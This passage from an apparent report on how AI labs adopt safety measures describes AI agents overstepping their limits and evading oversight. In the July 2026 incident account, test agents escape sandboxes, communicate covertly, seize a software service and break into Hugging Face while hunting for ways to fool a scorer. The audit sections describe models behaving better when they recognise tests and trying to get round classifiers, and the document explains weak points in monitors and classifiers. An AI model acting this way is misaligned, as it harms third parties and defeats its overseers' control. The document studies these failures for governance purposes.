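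One reason for the change, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, was that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but the pressure he described is still a real objection to strict triggers, because the people who run the tests know that a positive result could force such a slowdown.

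Gallagher describes similar cases at xAI and Google. xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Google released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on one difficult benchmark, and at first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied. It later said it had run additional evaluations, but it had not published them before the release.

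### If a rival releases first

A safety promise can also include terms that let the company relax it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements after a less careful rival releases a system, subject to four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

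There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents little extra harm by withholding a similar one, and it may lose customers to the less careful company. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because a second company's badly controlled model can cause an accident whatever the first company has released.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, found experts divided over the new framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories and OpenAI's decision to publish it voluntarily. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, called the changes part of a race to the bottom. The four conditions slow such a race, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Its safeguards could also be "more protective" than a rival's and still be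 weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 8 on an imaginary scale and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 2, the last condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 3. Preventing that drop would depend almost entirely on the condition about overall risk.

### Release dates

Leike wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, made a related complaint when he resigned in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted his view that the company's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's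 safety culture is broken*, Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a different way of thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use it and improves the safeguards. Some failures appear only in use, so the approach is more than an excuse for haste. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance group at Oxford, told Nolan that it works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would meet that condition.

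Safety work can also take longer than product work. French-Owen described how a small team built the first version of Codex in seven weeks. OpenAI later wrote that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex had taken several teams months of work. If a product takes seven weeks to build and its safeguard takes four months, the company has to start on the safeguard before the product exists or delay the launch.

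The money at stake makes it harder for companies to hold back. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while racing each other, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had resigned that February, writing in his departure letter of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", Intelligibberish reported.

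These complaints are mostly about culture, and it is difficult to link them to a particular tool that went unused because of a deadline. They also come from people who were unhappy enough to leave.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni believe OpenAI fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Outsiders can't settle that dispute. But Korbak and others also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns and unsure how they could work with outsiders. If so, the dismissals may slow the adoption of safety research even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because somebody has to keep pressing a busy training team to try a new monitor.

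### A cheaper model that is harder to read

The design of OpenAI's Astra model involved a more direct trade-off between efficiency and monitoring. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the model puts its reasoning into text. With a method called recurrent depth, or looped Transformers, the model passes its internal signals through one block of its network several times before it writes anything. Each pass does some of the reasoning but leaves no readable text. A monitor can then only read what the model writes between loops and observe the model's actions.

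Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cited studies in which models with hidden reasoning matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Savings of that size would let a company answer two to ten times as many requests with the same chips. Astra uses the method in only part of its network, so its savings may be smaller. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy. A company that keeps reasoning readable therefore gives up these advantages and also pays to run a monitor, which together could use up a large part of its safety budget.

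Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra, because competitors might take the method further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning readable and cared deeply about monitoring. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

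The letter from the dismissed researchers partly supports both sides. Korbak and colleagues mentioned work on the cause of a drop in monitorability in "Astra-class models". But they also called the less monitorable architectures "supposed", and complained that the leaked story had undermined their efforts to agree limits between companies. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how much of the drop came from the loops. If most of it came from the way OpenAI trained the model, OpenAI would sacrifice a lot by giving up the new design and regain little monitorability.

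### Good reasons to leave a method unused

A company that doesn't adopt a method may be right not to. The Superalignment team's main published result, in December 2023, came from experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. The team was preparing for systems far beyond those of the time, and it isn't obvious what a team training a model in 2024 should have done differently because of the result. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted more emphasis on testing current models than on theories about future ones. That priority was defensible, but it doesn't excuse breaking a promise of computing power.

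Other methods work in experiments but less well at scale. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI built a monitor to catch people using the model for cyberattacks. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 88.8% of the responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. OpenAI had chosen to accept more false alarms in order to catch more, and results on ordinary traffic would differ. Testers also found 132 cases that the monitor should have blocked but didn't.

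An internal monitor with similar accuracy would interrupt a lot of legitimate work if it stopped every action it flagged. That may be one reason OpenAI monitored its own employees' Codex sessions only after the fact. The company acknowledged that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm as a proper safeguard for internal deployment would.

A company may also think it has a better tool for the same problem. In 2025 OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models. Critics told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake given how persuasive chatbots had become. A safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI thought the change was reasonable, because manipulation is hard to assess before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon.

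*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) argued that some safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability, because models that do better on ordinary tests also do better on these benchmarks. Suppose a company tests honesty with factual questions, and the score rises from 60% to 75% because the new model knows more. The company can advertise this as progress in safety, although it has done nothing to make the model more honest. A company loses little by ignoring such a test. A more capable model may be safer in some ways, such as harming fewer people with wrong medical answers. But the company would have got that improvement without its safety team, so it isn't evidence that the safety spending worked.

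Finally, companies may be using more safety research than outsiders know. If French-Owen is right that OpenAI doesn't publish most of its safety work, some measures that look abandoned may be in use without having been announced.

### Telling insincerity from ordinary friction

A company can make a promise sincerely and then fail to keep it because each quarter some other project seems more urgent. To an outsider, this looks much the same as a promise nobody meant to keep. Someone with access to internal records could often tell the two apart.

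The full list of requests for extra chips in 2023 and 2024 would help explain why Superalignment did not get the chips it was promised. If executives turned down most teams at about the same rate, the company was short of chips and had promised more than it could deliver. If they refused the safety team but approved similar requests from product teams, they had decided that the promise mattered less than product work. That second conclusion would also require checking that the requests were equally good.

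For GPT-5.3-Codex, it would help to know when OpenAI first considered making the misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy. An early draft of the framework with that condition would support OpenAI's account that the wording was careless. If the condition first came up in early 2026, when the model was nearly ready, it would look much more like an excuse.

A pattern across many decisions would be better evidence than any single case. If a company is honestly confused, its decisions should sometimes cost it money, as some of OpenAI's did when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The cases Gallagher collected all favour release, but a watchdog looks for violations, so its list can't show how often companies chose the slower option. A fair sample would start with every model a company considered releasing over a year or two, including those it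 delayed.

It also matters whether a company adopts a measure once its excuse for leaving it out has gone. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that guardrails the company already used in production would have detected the models' behaviour in the July break-in. This is awkward for OpenAI, because an unproven method can't have been the obstacle to using those guardrails in the tests. Friction could still have been the obstacle if nobody was responsible for connecting them.

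Staff could fill some of the gaps, but the ones who talk have often left angry, and under OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about that provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he would fix it. Engineers who turned down a safety tool would be especially useful to interview, because they could explain whether it was slow, inaccurate or just unwelcome. The independent auditors that Altman agreed to in September 2026 are supposed to get ongoing access similar to an employee's. They could interview those engineers and read the records of chip requests, if OpenAI lets them ask about more than the models.

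## How safety research has become routine without an accident

Frontier developers have also made some safety research part of their normal work before anything went badly wrong. Four cases have enough public evidence to compare: training models from human feedback, classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, alignment audits before release, and OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' coding agents.

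### Training from human feedback

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody could write down as a formula, which they regarded partly as a safety problem. In their method, a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and RL then trains the system to earn high scores. If the clips score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A is

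eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

so a clip that scores one point more than its rival should win about 73% of the time. With about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

In 2017, OpenAI had no product that this could improve. By 2020 it was selling access to GPT-3, a language model that tended to continue a customer's text instead of following the instructions in it. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with more requests of the same kind. OpenAI's alignment team, which Leike led from 2021, used human feedback to fix this. Ouyang and colleagues described the result in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original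 GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. It made the model worse at some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax". They reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original training data. OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers in January 2022 and used a similar method for ChatGPT that November. Its main competitors soon trained their chatbots on human feedback too.

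No other piece of safety research has spread so widely, but it is less clear how much it improved safety. The training rewards whatever people prefer when they compare answers, which companies also needed for their products. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. A chatbot can similarly please a rater with an answer that sounds right, whether or not it is.

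### Classifiers for dangerous requests

A classifier, in this setting, is a smaller AI system that reads a conversation and blocks it if the content looks dangerous. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team published its version in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution"), had a language model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on those examples. It wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons.

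Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful attack. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of trying, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked over 95% of attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more in every 1,000 requests, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

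Anthropic already had a use for the work. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stronger protections once a model reaches certain capabilities, or once the company can't show that the model is well short of them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model needed those protections. It turned on the classifiers anyway, partly to refine them before it had to rely on them.

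Most of the reduction in compute came after this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first replaced separate checks of the question and the answer with one classifier that reads them together. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. The paper then added a first check that needs less compute, so that the classifier reads only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the calculations the main model is already doing. It passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier.

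| System | Computing cost compared with the older system | Serious holes per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for question and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of the classifiers adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The company also advertised an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% figure dates from January 2025. The older system in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new design, whose main achievement was making the classifiers cheap to run. The figures for serious vulnerabilities are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, which are too few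 to rank the newer systems.

Turning the method into a service took many people outside the research team's core. The 2026 paper lists three people as core contributors to the probes and 14 as contributors to the infrastructure. The infrastructure work affects safety as well as speed. While outsiders were attacking the prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be an engineering error that let a little more text through after the classifier had flagged it.

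Anthropic later accepted much more intrusive classifiers. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. Anthropic said its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A rate per session isn't comparable with a rate per request, but this is clearly a much bigger nuisance than 0.05%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By August, the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85%. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

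The classifiers covered less than outsiders had reason to think. From May 2025 to April 2026, they didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and had about 133 million exchanges on them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report hadn't considered these platforms.

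### Audits before release

An alignment audit looks for aims or habits that the developer didn't intend a model to have. In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which tested whether such an audit could work. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

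Two months later Anthropic included an alignment assessment in the system card for Claude Opus 4. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, added interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers weakened the internal signals that seemed to represent the model recognising that it was being tested, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. This suggested that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

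Much of the auditing is now automatic. One model plays the user and invents situations that might lead the model under test to misbehave, and another model grades the conversations. Anthropic needed this because people can't read enough conversations in the weeks before a release to find rare behaviour. By November 2026, the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (the same model with fewer restrictions) had separate sections on an automated audit, sandbox escapes, honesty, the model's internals and testing by the UK AI Security Institute (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. However, the new models voiced suspicion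 that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so the improvement may partly reflect better recognition of tests.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how much staff time or computing power an audit takes. Its alignment researchers developed the method, and the company uses the results as evidence in its risk reports. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sets out a chain of claims, one of which rests on the audit before release. Audit coverage is good for released models and weaker for others. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that hadn't been through the full set of tests because the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a separate review process for models before internal deployment.

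Anthropic even had a model audit the risk report. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes. The model wrote that the draft was largely faithful but criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and that addressing some of them in more detail would have been worthwhile with more time, but it published the report anyway. A review this quick is easy to adopt when it doesn't require anyone to change anything.

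### Monitoring coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents on its own computers grew out of its 2025 research on reading models' reasoning. By February 2026, the company was monitoring Codex in employees' sessions. Public accounts don't make clear who inside the company pushed for the monitoring.

Monitoring required almost no extra work from most employees, because the monitor read sessions after they had finished and produced few alerts. OpenAI hasn't said how much the computing power cost. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentioned only a "significant compute cost" when the company extended monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

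Anthropic built a similar system. It reported that monitoring Claude Opus 5 in internal use had found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. Both companies' monitoring covered evaluations least. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the July 2026 cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its own work had "missed" evaluations, above all those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had mostly checked a sample of transcripts afterwards.

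One explanation is that coding agents are a convenient place to start monitoring. Employees use them through a few common tools, so engineers can connect a monitor once and cover millions of sessions. Evaluations are harder to monitor because they run on many different systems, some of which belong to other organisations.

### What the cases have in common

Human feedback took four and a half years to go from first result to default use, monitoring took less than a year, and the classifiers took four months. Because all four cases are successes, any feature they share might be just as common among the tools that companies ignored, so it helps to look for exceptions.

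The most obvious shared feature is product value. Human feedback made GPT-3 easier to sell, and strong classifiers let Anthropic offer Fable to everyone, as its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states. But Anthropic also adopted an expensive measure with little immediate benefit to customers. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks and graders it uses in RL, faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide what it was thinking. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the underlying system. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

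Around the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It did all this before the July break-ins. There had been no accident, but staff had seen the problems in their own systems. Better environments presumably also make better models, so the work had some product value.

Low cost seems to matter less than one might expect. Anthropic switched on its first classifiers when the published estimate of their cost was above 20%, and reduced that cost afterwards. Once a company pays for a measure on every conversation, it has a reason to assign engineers to make it cheaper. A researcher who waits for a tool to become cheap before offering it to a company may therefore be waiting for a cost reduction that only the company can make. Low cost also isn't enough to get a measure adopted. Running the classifiers on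 the contractors' conversations would have added very little to Anthropic's costs, but they stayed off for those conversations for eleven months.

The Safeguards team was also clearly responsible for how well those classifiers worked, but apparently nobody had the job of listing every route by which a person could reach a model without them. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged bad training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. OpenAI's Superalignment team also had a clear responsibility, but it couldn't get what it needed.

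Safety researchers might most like to have a number that can block a launch. Anthropic's capability thresholds helped the classifiers indirectly. The company hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold, but the possibility gave everyone a deadline for getting the classifiers to work. No such number applied to human feedback or OpenAI's monitoring.

The numbers also leave more room for judgment than they appear to. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards regularly, thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, but he objected when Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Shortly before, an outside estimate had found that AI research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast. Companies can also change the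 thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. In 2026 it changed this to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and concluded that its models didn't meet the new threshold.

The most consistent pattern in the successful cases seems to be that each measure solved a problem for somebody outside the safety team. The product team wanted a model that followed instructions, and later a model it could release without waiting months. The people writing risk reports needed evidence. Even the April freeze let Anthropic's engineers clean up a system that had become hard to manage. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of cases at two companies, but it also fits the Superalignment team's main result, which addressed a question that no other team was asking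 yet.

### How outside research gets in

Published research can end up in a product. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal described linear probes as a way to understand neural networks. Nearly ten years later, a probe was checking Claude's conversations. Cunningham and colleagues describe its training method as closely related to another team's recent work. Developers also draw on published policy proposals. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, first proposed the kind of scaling policy that Anthropic adopted, and OpenAI says the same proposal influenced its own approach.

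Open tools leave less work for the company that adopts them. Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool, in October 2025 for others to use. Anthropic also uses outside tools. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported results on a test from Gray Swan, a security startup, that involves hidden malicious instructions. Tests like this are an easy form of exportable research to adopt because a company can use them without changing how it trains its models.

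A contract gives outsiders access that a published paper or a public product doesn't. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws, organised the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. The UK and US governments' testing institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked various versions of them. In Anthropic's own paid programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the programme did.

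METR has gone further and reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in part of the February 2026 risk report. It used a confidential supplement that included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring how much AI was speeding up research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines it had anticipated. The outside reviewers directly influenced what Anthropic told the public, though not necessarily how it trained its models.

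Hiring is probably the strongest route, because the researcher brings knowledge that never appears in a paper and gains access to the developer's systems. Leike worked at DeepMind when he helped write the 2017 paper on human feedback, led the alignment team at OpenAI when it applied the method to GPT-3, and later gave high-level guidance to the classifier project at Anthropic. But the outside organisation loses the researcher, who may then be unable to publish.

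Companies can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. They relaxed some of their usual safeguards for the tests and published the results in August. Each company could see how the other's tests worked on its own models. But this was a single exercise with models that were already public, so neither company had to delay a release over the other's findings.

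All these routes become harder to use as the research gets closer to the company's most sensitive systems. An outside researcher can't train a probe on Claude, because a probe needs the model's internal calculations and Anthropic doesn't share them. In the experiment with hidden objectives, the only team that failed was the one without such access, which suggests how much it matters. Researchers can use open models instead, but then someone at the company has to repeat the work on its own models before anyone knows whether the results apply to them.

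Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Sharma and colleagues left out classifier details that would have helped attackers, and a company that shares a model's weights can't take them back. But companies also decide what to hide about their own failures. Anthropic removed one incident from its August 2026 risk report. The Claude model that reviewed the draft described the incident as among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and wrote that the company could have published a less specific account. For a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic let METR read the hidden passages and comment on whether they should be hidden. This gives outsiders some check on the decision, but it does little for researchers elsewhere who might have found a solution.

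### What the law requires

California and the European Union have both tried to make some of this practice a legal requirement. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk.

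Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess four kinds of risk: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model and normally use independent evaluators as well as its own. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act.

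OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet both sets of requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains in place, and OpenAI (2026) still calls it the foundation of its approach. Much of the new document describes existing practices, and the clearest additions are procedural. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once a year, publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and decide every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. If it finds it has broken the EU code, it will write a plan to correct the breach. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes.

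In 2025, OpenAI stopped testing models for manipulation before release. The EU code lists manipulation as a risk that companies must address, so OpenAI's framework now has a heading for it, but the tests have not resumed. Under that heading, OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory", sets no capability levels, and suggests that monitoring after release may be the best response.

Requiring a company to publish a policy is different from requiring it to adopt a measure. Suppose one law requires a company to publish its policy on monitoring training runs, and another forbids any run in which a model uses tools without a monitor. The company can comply with the first law by writing that it monitors runs "where appropriate", but to comply with the second it needs a working monitor on every run in which a model uses tools.

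SB 53 lies between the two, because a company must also do what it has published. If OpenAI wrote that it monitored every training run, California could fine it for missing one. This makes a voluntary promise closer to an enforceable rule, though a company can respond by promising less, as Anthropic did in its thinner legal document. A company has less discretion where the law itself specifies an action. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code also requires companies to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, whereas OpenAI's framework states only that the company "may" seek outside advice.

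A law that required particular measures could also hold companies to outdated ones. If California had required the classifiers of January 2025 by name, Anthropic might have had to keep running a system that cost far more and worked less well than the one it built a year later. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring coverage and leaving the method open. For instance, they could require companies to monitor all tool-using tests of their most capable models and report the share they missed. OpenAI's framework lists monitoring among its safety measures, but mainly for models after launch. OpenAI does not promise in the framework to have a monitor read a model's reasoning during internal tests, so it could apparently follow the framework and still leave those tests unmonitored, as it did in July.

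## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and the warnings before it

The tests that OpenAI left unmonitored in July 2026 measured how well its models could hack. In one of them, ExploitGym, a model has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to see what the models could do at their best. It started tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task with their own tools. The agents ran in sandboxes without internet access, and OpenAI intended each one to work alone.

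Some of the agents found a way to communicate through an internal service that supplied them with software, and from there they reached the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

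According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Targeting Hugging Face did not even help the agents cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had got the text, but the agents believed an automated scorer would, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. They thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how the scorer worked.

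| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other notes during training and reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May |
| June 26–27 | Took control of the software service | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7 |
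| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16–17 | Went on probing OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–21 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, traced the break-in to its own agents and disclosed its role |

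### Two early sightings

The first note dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run couldn't find a file it needed and left a message asking other agents for it. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and had also seen agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. OpenAI hasn't identified the team or said what its members thought was happening. Word of what the team saw didn't reach the leaders who handled the outage in July. When WIRED asked why, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

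The team may have found the note unremarkable, because models in training often try odd things and OpenAI was constantly finding and patching reward hacks. A request for a missing file could easily have looked like one more of these. The internet access is harder to excuse, because it meant a barrier had failed. OpenAI has since promised to write down which model behaviours staff must report and which teams must respond, so the team in May probably had no clear rule to follow.

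The second sighting, on June 27, was more serious. A security tool raised an alert about something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that its agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other systems. They therefore knew the central facts two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

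OpenAI hasn't published their reasoning. One likely explanation is that hacking looks normal in a hacking test. A security analyst who sees a program probing the company's network suspects an intruder, and usually stops worrying after learning that it is part of a colleague's experiment. An alignment researcher with the same evidence would more likely have asked why agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating.

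It is also unclear who could have stopped the test. The on-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI's account doesn't identify anyone who then made a decision. The company later promised to clarify who may pause or end a run when a model shows signs of misalignment, which suggests that this was unclear in June. The agents had taken administrator control of the software service the day before the alert, and they kept using it for another week. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed this earlier break-in at a security conference in August.

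### An outage and a repair

Late on July 4 the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service, and it stopped working. An alert followed on July 5, and this time the responders found clear signs of an intrusion, including a user account and settings that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had identified and started a replacement. On July 6 OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. Testing resumed the next day.

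This was a fairly quick response to a compromised server. But the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board, which responders had found eight days earlier. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that his investigators' theory that day was wildly different from what the company had since learned.

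OpenAI removed the agents' access and then restarted the same kind of agents on the same kind of tasks. Infrastructure teams normally find the part that failed and stop it from failing the same way again. This works for a bug, and often for an outside attacker, who has to start over after losing access. But the research model had gone through training while the first message board existed, and rebuilding the server did not change what it had learned during that time. Agents were back on the internet early on July 8 and had a new message board later that day.

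A team treating the event as misalignment would have asked why the agents sought control of the server and whether they would do so again. Answering those questions would have required someone to read what the agents wrote at the time. The repair made it slightly less likely that anyone would do this, because it cleared the old messages from the live service, although OpenAI had kept a copy of the storage.

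The leaders who handled the outage had the power to stop the tests but lacked the most important information. The people who had that information apparently couldn't stop the tests and hadn't been told to alert someone who could. The timing may have made this worse, since June 27 was a Saturday and the outage fell on the Independence Day weekend, but there is no evidence that staffing affected either decision.

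### How OpenAI found out

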